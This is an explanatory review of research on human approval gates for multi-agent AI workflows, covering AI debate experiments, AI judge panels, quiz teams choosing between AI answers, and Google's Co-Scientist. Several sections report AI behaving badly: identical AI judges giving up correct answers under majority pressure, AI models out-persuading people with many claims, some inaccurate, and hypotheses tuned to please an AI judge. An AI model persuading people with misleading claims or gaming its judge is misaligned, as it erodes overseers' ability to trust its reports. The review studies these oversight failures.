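In a separate experiment, Carro and colleagues used panels of three or seven AI judges instead of people. They instructed some judges to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. They gave each side a majority of one in half of the panels. The judges read a debate, answered, then discussed it with each other.

When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who had the correct answer gave in to the majority more often than minority judges who had the wrong answer switched to the correct one.

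| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Lack of confidence does not explain this, because the correct minority judges were on average more confident than the wrong ones. The varied panels, which combined five models with different personal backgrounds written into the prompts, reversed the pattern, but the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. Because models and backgrounds varied together, either could have caused the reversal.

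The finding for identical panels is less certain than it looks. In the three-judge panels, the difference between correct and wrong minorities was not significant after the researchers adjusted for confidence. The researchers also told the judges to argue from an assigned belief but to revise it if the reasons were good enough, so some may have held out to follow the first instruction.

Pressure from the majority was much clearer. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In varied panels of seven, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. A workflow that uses AI judges before the approval gate should therefore mix models and avoid forcing agreement.

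In the human discussion groups, about as many people moved from wrong to right (4.7%) as from right to wrong (5.5%), so the experiment does not show that people behave the same way. However, people can also feel pressure from AI advisers who agree with each other, as they did in the University of Tokyo experiment.

### Debates about COVID-19

The topics in those debates were obscure, so few participants are likely to have cared much about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources, either as two opposing debaters or as a single consultant that was right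 half the time. Judges could ask questions over three rounds.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Final advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for mainstream judges, who already accepted the scientific consensus, and for sceptics. The 15.2 points therefore do not show that debate mainly helps the mainstream group. Consultancy, however, made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. For sceptics, the final advantage of debate over consultancy was not statistically significant.

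When a consultant wrongly contradicted them, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept their correct answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. In debates, 8.6% of all mainstream judgements changed from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% in consultancy. Hearing an opposing argument therefore seems to have made mainstream judges less likely to abandon a correct answer.

Judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues reached a final accuracy of 70.1%, well above the 57.6% in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. However, they also started with much higher accuracy, had sources and could question the debaters, and these differences could explain the higher score. The 448 debate sessions came from at most 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 448 independent judgements. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so the seven-point gain for people applies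 only to claims about COVID-19.

### When the judge already knows what the AI recommends

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline to compare debate against. Real AI systems are usually right more often, and the engineer at an approval gate normally knows which answer most agents prefer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this more realistic situation in *Confirmation bias*. The title refers to people's tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe.

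In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's own answer was right on three of the four, and the researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Everyone could question the chatbot, but half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This is close to comparing a yes-or-no gate with a choice gate.

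In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right 75% of the time. The arguments helped people when the AI was wrong, and the researchers found no comparable loss in accuracy when it was right. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and each person saw only one question that the AI had answered wrongly, so the result needs repeating.

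It is also hard to tell how people caught the AI's mistakes. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the AI's original error. In 20, the AI switched to the right answer on its own. In 40, people found contradictions in its replies or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. These methods might not work with a model whose mistakes are consistent.

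The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. They saw GPT-4's answer and explanation for each of 48 questions, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The AI's answer was again right 75% of the time. The half of the freelancers who also received AI-written suggestions about what to check were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who worked without AI help also averaged 73%, but that group is too small for a firm comparison.

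Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This effect persisted in the second wave of participants, who were offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of the claims leading to it. At the shop, the engineer could confirm that the vendor's tool works and that support ends in six weeks, then feel surer about migrating without learning anything about the backup.

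An engineer who wants to avoid this could first work out what would make the recommended action fail, and check for it. The gate could help by showing the evidence and both sides' reasons before showing which position has more support. The experiments did not directly test that order, but it would delay the information most likely to influence the engineer's search.

### Who speaks first

The order of the arguments can also influence a judge. Carro and colleagues found in earlier work that judges may favour the second speaker when one debater replies to the other within the same round. In their 2026 experiment, they therefore had both debaters write at the same time. One argument still had to appear first on the page, so they made two versions of each debate with the arguments swapped.

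Swapping the order of the two sides across judges makes the average result fairer but does not protect an individual judge from the effect of order. If judges are right 68% of the time when the true side comes second and 48% when it comes first, an experiment with equal numbers of both versions would report 58%, hiding the 20-point difference. An engineer sees only one version, so the order could decide the outcome.

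A gate with two reviewers could show them the positions in different orders and compare their choices before they talk. Four positions can be ordered 24 ways, but four rotations of the list are enough to put every position in each place once. The workflow's records would then show whether reviewers often choose whatever comes last. A single reviewer could reread the positions in reverse order before making an important decision, although none of these experiments measured whether that helps.

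### Can an opponent protect people from persuasive errors?

Debate can reward arguments that persuade the judge, even if they are false. This problem might be large. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and 56 elite competitive debaters held text conversations with people about political issues. The human debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

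The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached human experts. Across conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Similarly, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the factors that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

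The usual reply is that an opponent in a debate can expose errors. In the persuasion experiments, people heard only one side and discussed political opinions, which had no answer key. With an opponent present, judges abandoned correct answers much less often than with a consultant, both in the COVID-19 debates and in Carro and colleagues' debate-only group.

An opposing debater only partly protects the judge from being misled, because the judge still has to recognise a good rebuttal. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing the style of one side's arguments moved human verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong.

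For the same reason, it would be better to give each position the same space, however many agents support it. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, both sides had the same word limit. At the shop, four agents favour migration and one favours waiting. If each writes 100 words, the engineer reads 400 words for migrating and 100 for waiting, and the extra claims could persuade the engineer even if they are repetitive or wrong.

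### From two assigned sides to several chosen positions

In debate experiments, one of the two answers is always correct. At an approval gate, all the agents may have missed the best option, and a judge who only compares their arguments might never look for it. Each answer in the experiments also has exactly one advocate, so judges can't learn anything from the number of supporters. At a gate, the agents have chosen their own positions, and the position with more supporters is often more likely to be right.

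This makes the judge's task harder in one important way. In the invented set of 100 split cases from earlier, the majority was right in 70 and a minority in 15. Suppose an engineer ignores the vote count and picks the correct side 57.6% of the time, whichever side that is. The rescue rate is then 57.6% and the wrongful override rate 42.4%:

0.576 × 15 − 0.424 × 70 ≈ −21 cases

Accuracy would fall from 70% to 49%. A judge who was right 70.1% of the time, as people were after the COVID-19 debates, would still get about ten fewer cases right. To keep accuracy at 70%, the engineer would need to pick the correct side more than 82% of the time (70 divided by 85).

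A sensible engineer would consider both the vote and the arguments. The majority starts with odds of about 4.7 to 1 of being right. In the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, even the most confident judges were right only 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. If the engineer's impression that the minority argued better is only that reliable, it isn't enough to outweigh the majority. A fact the engineer can verify, such as that no test restore has succeeded, could be enough.

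Elasky and colleagues tested a format closer to a real approval gate, though with AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it, so neither had to defend a position it would not have chosen. In three of five pairs of models, the judge was clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones when it heard from the critic as well as the proposer, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions.

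In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests testing whether an agent can find real errors before including its objections in the human approval step.

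One independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A workflow might therefore save money by showing the engineer a proposal and one good objection instead of a long debate, but this would still need testing with people as judges. Human choices among three or more positions also need testing, since the human experiments here offered only two answers.

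## Quiz teams choosing between AI answers, and people who step in during a debate

Few of the people who judged debates about obscure technologies knew much about them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who knew their subject, 23 quiz players who chose between answers from AI agents in two live tournaments. The players had competed for 3.2 years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows.

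### How the game worked

Each of the nine teams had up to three players and two AI agents. Entrants to an open competition had built the 16 agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. The agents' accuracy on the study's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Teams took turns picking their agents, knowing only the agents' nicknames, such as "Magicarp", and their performance so far.

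Games alternated between two kinds of question. In a tossup, a moderator read out clues that got easier, and any player or AI agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost five and barred the whole team from answering that question. Nobody reviewed an AI agent's answer before it counted. A team that distrusted an agent could only mute it for the rest of the game, either at the start or between questions, to stop it from interrupting.

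The team that wins the tossup gets a bonus question with three parts. For each part, the players first agree on an answer without help, then see an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two AI agents. They then face a choice gate, where they keep their first answer, adopt an AI answer or give a new one. Only this final answer counts towards the score. On one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they first answered nitrogen. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other nitrogen with 87%, and the players correctly stayed with nitrogen.

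### How accurate the teams were

Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the three answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final answers beat a randomly picked AI agent by 22 percentage points. Most of this gain must have come from choosing well between the agents. Always picking the right agent when there was one would have beaten a random pick by 18.2 points. Since a random pick is wrong half the time when only one agent is right, exactly one agent was right on about 36% of the questions. The players had the right answer when neither agent did on only 3.6% of the questions (81.2 minus 77.6).

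When players did not know the answer and had to decide which AI agent to trust, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time. The people who judged debates about obscure technologies and COVID-19 did worse. Quiz questions may suit this kind of choice unusually well, because players who cannot recall a name can often recognise it and check it against the clues.

Teams' final accuracy was slightly higher than the share of questions on which any player or agent had started with the right answer. Gor and colleagues report that teams found a correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the agents had one at first. Sometimes an AI agent's explanation includes the right answer even though the agent chose another, so a team that reads the explanations can find an answer that no one had chosen.

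The design of the questions helped the teams, because the writers aimed for questions on which players and AI would have different strengths. The agents did better than the players by more than 20 points on 45% of the questions, and the players did better by that margin on 11%. A team would gain less where people and AI tend to make the same mistakes. The table also leaves out a simple vote among the players and their two agents, which would show how much the discussion added.

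### What the selection table can and cannot show

To find out how teams chose, one of the researchers watched video recordings and noted the reasons that players gave. The resulting table covers 682 cases that meet three conditions:

- The team changed its first answer.
- It had a real choice, because the AI agents disagreed with each other or their shared answer contradicted the players'.
- At least one of the three original answers was correct.

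In 55.0% of these cases, the agents agreed and the team adopted their answer. The third column below shows percentages of the other 307 cases. The case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| How the team chose | Cases | Share of the other cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the agents' shared answer | 375 | – | 100% |
| Own knowledge | 231 | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An AI explanation | 30 | 9.8% | 83.3% |
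| No clear reason | 22 | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI agent's reputation | 13 | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| AI confidence scores | 11 | 3.6% | 54.5% |

The perfect score for agreement comes mostly from the third condition, which removes questions where nobody had the right answer. Suppose the players start with a wrong answer on 100 questions and switch to a different answer that both agents share. If the agents are right on 75 of them, the team's accuracy is 75%. But nobody had the right answer on the other 25, so the filter removes them and the table reports 75 correct out of 75. A mistake could appear in this row only if players gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that both agents shared, and the study's count of reliance errors includes no such case. A more realistic figure comes from the decisions where players had no answer or were unsure, about half of the total. They adopted an AI answer 96.3%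 of the time, and the AI was correct in 73.4% of these cases.

The filter also inflates the percentages in the other rows. If no correct answer had been available in, say, 15% of the choices that teams based on their own knowledge, the 90.9% would fall to about 77%. After the filter, guessing between a right and a wrong AI answer would succeed half the time, so the 54.5% for confidence scores (six correct answers out of 11) is no better than chance.

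The first condition excludes every case in which players kept their original answer. Some of those cases were successes, like the nitrogen question, and others were failures in which players trusted their own knowledge too much. The table therefore measures only how well players' knowledge guided them when they changed their answers.

The comparison also does not establish that knowledge caused the better choices. Players may use their own knowledge when they can and turn to the explanations when they are stuck, so the questions in the second group were probably harder. Players relied on explanations in only 30 cases. They chose correctly in 25 of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 93%, and that range includes the score for own knowledge. The researcher's labels add some uncertainty, because players may say "I know this" about an answer they recognised only after an AI agent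 suggested it. The figures in the paper's main text also differ slightly from those in its table, including 92.4% for own knowledge in the text.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same AI answers to players who had studied the topic and to players who had studied something else, and hide the AI's explanations from half of each group.

### When knowledge gets in the way

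Players' confidence in their first answer strongly affected how they used the AI. The rates below are approximate because the group sizes add up to more than 1,440.

| Players' first answer | Error | When confident | When unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Did not adopt a correct AI answer | 16.9% | 1.1% |
| Right | Gave it up for a wrong AI answer | 1.3% | 8.8% |

The riskiest cases were those where the players were wrong and one AI agent repeated their mistake. In 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%), the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer. When the players were confident, this happened in 17 of 21 cases. At a choice gate, this is a failed rescue in which the person and one agent form the wrong majority.

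Players were much better at defending their own correct answers. In 62 cases, they were right and both AI agents were wrong, and they gave up the right answer in only eight. The main text attributes such errors to AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, but in the detailed counts, all eight occurred when the agents gave different answers.

Teams that were better at quizzes were not necessarily better at using AI. Middling teams struck the best balance between trusting and doubting its advice, while some strong teams ignored too much correct advice and some weak teams accepted too much wrong advice. With only nine teams, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The results still suggest asking the engineer at the online shop for a confidence rating along with a first answer. If the engineer is confident and one agent agrees, the gate could show the strongest opposing evidence first.

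Confidence scores from the AI agents would be a poor way to choose that evidence. When the players and the AI disagreed, picking the answer by the AI's stated confidence did little better than chance. Each developer designed the scores differently, so one agent's 93% was not comparable to another's 87%. Prakash's weighted scores have the same weakness.

Explanations contained more useful information, though players did not always use the right parts. An explanation that showed an understanding of the question was the best sign of a correct answer, but players were drawn to explanations with quotation marks or wording similar to the question. Citing specific clues as evidence both signaled a correct answer and attracted players. In one case, Magicarp agreed with the players' wrong answer with 95% confidence, while another agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players trusted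 the second agent's citation more because it came from the question, so they switched to that agent's answer, which was correct.

### Muting an agent before it answers

Teams have to decide whether to mute an AI agent before anyone has seen its answer. In one tossup, an agent interrupted after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the agent.

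Gor and colleagues estimate that muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams and captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points, and too early in another 18%, by an average of 9.8 questions in a 20-question game. These estimates involve some guesswork, because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if the agent had not interrupted.

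A muted agent still offered answers on the bonus questions. The shop could similarly withdraw an unreliable agent's permission to change the database but keep showing its advice. The engineer could then be strict about which agents may act and still see all the agents' arguments.

### Letting a non-expert steer the agents

In the quiz, the AI agents never answered each other, and the players chose once both had finished. A person can also step in while agents are still debating. *Position: Human Don't need to Know the Answer to Help* (2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that people can improve the result even if they could not solve the problem alone. When the agents disagree, a language model summarises the dispute as a choice between two options. A person picks the one that seems right, and the agents continue from there. The paper says these choices can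 stop wrong arguments from overwhelming agents that were reasoning correctly.

Other experiments also show that debate can make answers less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents sometimes did better without debate than after exchanging reasons, and debate always lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. *Interruptible Multi Agent Debate* describes a system that lets agents interrupt each other. The system reveals each message one sentence at a time and discards the rest after an interruption, so an agent can't expand a misleading claim into a long explanation. In one test, with one correct agent against two wrong ones, the group reached the right answer 49.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% and 43.7% for two other methods. This result supports early intervention, but the test involved only AI agents, not people.

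Whether a person's intuition would help depends on how well the agents settle disputes without it. Let *h* be the share of disputes in which the person picks the right side, *d* the share in which the agents would end up right on their own, and *s* the probability that they follow the person's choice. If they are right at the usual rate *d* whenever they do not follow it, then:

accuracy with the person = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*d*

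change = *s*(*h* − *d*)

So the person has to be right more often than the agents would be on their own, not just more often than a coin toss. Suppose someone is right 57.6% of the time, like the judges of debates about obscure technologies, and the agents follow 80% of their choices. Accuracy rises by about 11 points if the agents alone would be right in 43.7% of disputes, but falls by about 10 points if they would be right in 70%. The person cannot tell which kind of dispute they are dealing with.

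The case for non-expert intuition also needs stronger support than a position paper can give. NeurIPS (2025) describes position papers as arguments for a viewpoint, whereas research papers report completed advances, and reviewers judge the two by different criteria. A convincing test would compare the person's choices with random ones, because any interruption might help by making the agents reconsider. It would also compare them with the choices of an AI model that reads the same summary. If the model chose equally well, the workflow would not need to stop for a person.

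### Choosing during the debate or after it

Suppose the shop's workflow pauses after the agents' first answers, when three favour migrating and two favour waiting, so that the engineer can decide whether the untested backup is a good enough reason to delay. If the engineer says yes, the objection won't be forgotten, and the agents can spend the remaining rounds planning how to test the backup.

But the engineer might wrongly remember that a colleague restored the backup last month, and answer no. The two cautious agents may then drop their objection, making the final recommendation unanimous. The engineer sees five agents in agreement, although some are only repeating the engineer's mistake. In the quiz, a single AI agent that made the same mistake as the players, without having seen their answer, was often enough to keep them from the right answer. Agreement with the engineer is much weaker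 evidence after the engineer has steered the debate.

A late choice avoids this problem because the agents form their positions without knowing what the person thinks, but it requires more reading. If five agents each write 150 words for their first answer and for each of two rounds, the transcript has 2,250 words and takes more than nine minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A 100-word summary of one dispute takes less than half a minute, but the debate has to pause for every new dispute, and somebody has to be available each time. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, by He, Kim and colleagues, reports a user study which found that people can effectively supervise a plan by inspecting and changing its intermediate reasoning. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes, the control it gives and the risk involved.

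A gate that opens only when agents disagree has to check for disagreement early. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, the judges were unanimous on only 25% of cases before one round removed nearly all their disagreement. A workflow that checked only the final votes would almost never call the person. The shop could use the agents' first answers to decide whether to involve the engineer, and still wait until the end of the debate to ask the engineer to choose.

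Early input is also less risky when it adds a fact instead of picking a side. The engineer could tell the agents where to find the backup log, and they could check it and draw their own conclusions. If the engineer does pick a side, the workflow can save its state first and run the remaining rounds twice, once with the engineer's choice and once without. This doubles the computation for those rounds, but if the two runs end differently, the engineer will know the recommendation may depend on their choice.

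## Scientists and designers choosing when no answer key exists

A scientist who picks one of several AI-generated hypotheses may need months of laboratory work to find out whether it was right, while quiz players find out within seconds. The scientist also usually never learns how the rejected hypotheses would have done. For a designer choosing between posters, there may be no right answer. To count rescues and wrongful overrides in such cases, researchers would first have to decide what makes a choice good, then measure the rejected options as well as the chosen ones.

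### How Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Co-Scientist is a multi-agent system from Google that proposes research hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues first described it in a February 2025 preprint, and Nature published the latest version, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in May 2026. The agents in the study ran on Gemini 2.0, now an old model.

A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, for example to find existing drugs that might treat a particular cancer. The agents then repeat these steps:

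1. The Generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for errors and checks whether it is new.
3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and decides which is better.
4. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. Its versions join the list as new entries and leave the originals in place, so a bad revision can't destroy a good idea.
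5. The Meta-review agent summarises the most common criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

The process ends with a choice gate, where the scientist receives a long ranked list with an overview and chooses what to test. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final review took about three hours.

The Ranking agent simulates a debate over several turns to choose between leading hypotheses, but uses a single comparison for lower-ranked pairs. It also prioritizes new and highly ranked hypotheses when selecting pairs to compare. This saves computation, but an unusual hypothesis that loses its first comparisons may get few chances to move up, and the scientist may never read far enough down the list to see it.

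### What an Elo rating measures

The Ranking agent turns its decisions into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If hypothesis A has rating *R*ₐ and hypothesis B has rating *R*ᵦ, the standard formula for A's expected score is:

*E*ₐ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

Each new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1,200. If hypothesis A has risen to 1,400 and hypothesis B is still at 1,200, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^((1,200 − 1,400)/400)), or about 0.76. This means A should win about 76 of 100 comparisons with B.

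After each comparison, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down. In the standard version, the change is *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the change. An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. With a *K* of 32, A would gain about 8 points for beating B and lose about 24 for losing to it.

*EvoScientist* (2026), which describes another system for generating research ideas, explains why developers like to rank ideas by comparing them in pairs. An AI judge only has to pick the better of two ideas, so it needs no consistent scale for scoring each one separately, and the ranking can be stable even if some judgements are wrong.

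However, the 76% is the chance of winning before an AI judge, not the chance that an experiment will succeed. Hypothesis A could have a 2% chance of working in the laboratory and hypothesis B a 3% chance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, warns that debate scores and Elo tournaments usually amount to one model grading another. Gottweis and colleagues also note that their Elo scores are not based on independent ground truth.

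This matters for some of the paper's main results. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses also overtook the experts' own best guesses. But the Meta-review agent feeds criticisms from the tournament back to the agents that write the hypotheses, so later hypotheses could satisfy the judge better without being more likely to be true.

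Experts' opinions give weaker support. On 11 of the goals, experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three single models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give every system an average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

An AI judge is more useful when it can search the web. In one test, the Reflection agent reviewed ideas that had already been published. It gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. A scientist at the gate should therefore be able to see which papers the agent found, not just its verdict that an idea is new.

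### Choosing leukaemia drugs

Co-Scientist searched existing drugs for candidates to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory tests, favouring drugs that act on several processes in the disease. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells.

The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited several types of leukaemia cell. It worked best on KG-1a cells, halving their viability at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous control cells. But MOLM-13 cells needed 1,750 nanomolar, almost ten times as much as the control cells. Whether KIRA6 is a good choice therefore depends on the type of leukaemia being treated, and these results come only from tests on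 cells in a dish.

Three of the five drugs the oncologists chose worked, which could reflect good judgement or a good list. If 15 of the other 25 drugs would also have worked, the success rate would be 60% in both groups and the oncologists' choices would have added nothing. If only three of the other 25 would have worked, the oncologists would have found half of the useful drugs by testing a sixth of the list. The five results are consistent with both possibilities. The success rate for the chosen drugs is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 95%.

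### The liver-fibrosis comparison

In liver fibrosis, scar tissue builds up after long-term damage. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how changes in the epigenome might contribute to the disease. The epigenome is the chemical marks and packaging on DNA that influence which genes a cell uses. Co-Scientist recommended testing drugs that block three kinds of protein involved in these changes. For comparison, one of the researchers reviewed the literature and chose two other targets.

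The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. They added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, a signalling protein that caused fibrosis in the organoids. Cells that made collagen, the main material in scar tissue, glowed under a microscope. A stain for cell nuclei showed whether the drug was also killing cells.

| Target | Who proposed it | Drugs tested | Result |
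|---|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | ZEN-3694, I-BET762 and JQ1 | All three blocked fibrosis without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | Did not reduce fibrosis and was toxic |
| EZH2 | Researcher | GSK126 | Did not reduce fibrosis |
| SMARCA2/4 | Researcher | PFI-3 | Did not reduce fibrosis |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of the researcher's two did. This is encouraging for Co-Scientist, but five targets are too few to show that it chose better. If two of the five targets were going to work and the people and the AI had divided them up at random, both successes would have landed among the AI's three targets 30% of the time:

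(3/5) × (2/4) = 0.3

Each of the researcher's targets also had only one drug to represent it, while BRD4 had three. A poor drug can make a good target look useless, so having three drugs gave BRD4 a better chance.

The successful ideas were not entirely new either. Vorinostat, a cancer drug already approved in the US, had reduced liver fibrosis in earlier rodent studies, and EZH2 inhibitors had done the same in mice. Drugs that worked in the organoids may still fail in patients, because the organoids contained no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Twelve of the paper's 21 authors worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

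The study compares two sources of ideas and does not test how well people choose among ideas. According to Gottweis and colleagues, experts selected the three AI hypotheses from the top-ranked ones. However, the comparison contains no results for the hypotheses the experts did not select, so the two successes could be due to the system, the experts or both.

### Expert scores before and after the work

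Experiments in computer science are cheaper, which makes larger comparisons possible. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) studied ideas for new ways to prompt language models, some written by human researchers and others by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had scored the written proposals from 1 to 10.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea without knowing whether it came from a person or the AI. They chose their preferred topics and were randomly assigned an idea from those topics. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers could adjust details such as the datasets but could not change the central method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

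| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the work began, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but these differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once. The clearest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

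The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. When they had only a proposal, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Once they had results, they noticed poor performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. In one project, a new method for producing empathetic replies was hardly better than a basic prompt.

Some AI proposals were also too ambitious for a small team to carry out in full. Six included evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Removing these six proposals from the analysis did not change the conclusion.

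The early scores hardly predicted which individual projects would turn out well, which matters even more for an approval gate. Overall scores before and after the work correlated at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects, and the 95% interval for AI ideas runs from roughly −0.48 to 0.32. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers such correlations, so the early scores may be more informative than the figures suggest. But someone who funded the highest-scoring proposals would have had little reason to expect the best results.

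The ideas were all about prompting, and the AI model is now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to other fields or newer systems, but untested proposals are probably hard to judge in those cases too. People reviewing proposals at a gate before the work begins can still catch those that are unsafe, impossible or already published.

A workflow could use two gates to choose among the remaining proposals. At the first, the person picks several proposals for a small trial. At the second, they see the results and choose one to carry out in full. At the online shop, restoring the backup on a test machine would be such a trial. The difficulty is that a trial would have to cost much less than the full work and still reveal the main problems. In the study by Si and colleagues, a researcher earned about $2,660 for an average project, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and each review of a finished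 project cost $50.

### Does a longer list lead to a better choice?

Co-Scientist can produce far more hypotheses than a laboratory could test. A longer list is more likely to contain an excellent hypothesis, but that only helps if someone can find it.

Suppose that people's scores and the true quality of ideas both follow a bell curve, and let *r* be the correlation between them. If someone picks the highest-scoring of *N* ideas, the expected quality of their choice, measured in standard deviations above the average idea, is:

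expected gain = *r* × *m*(*N*)

Here *m*(*N*) is the average of the highest of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

| Number of ideas | Gain if *r* = 0.1 | Gain if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A person with good judgement (*r* = 0.5) gets more from three ideas than a person with poor judgement (*r* = 0.1) gets from 100. When judgement is poor, spending money on better evidence about each idea is likely to achieve more than spending it on more ideas.

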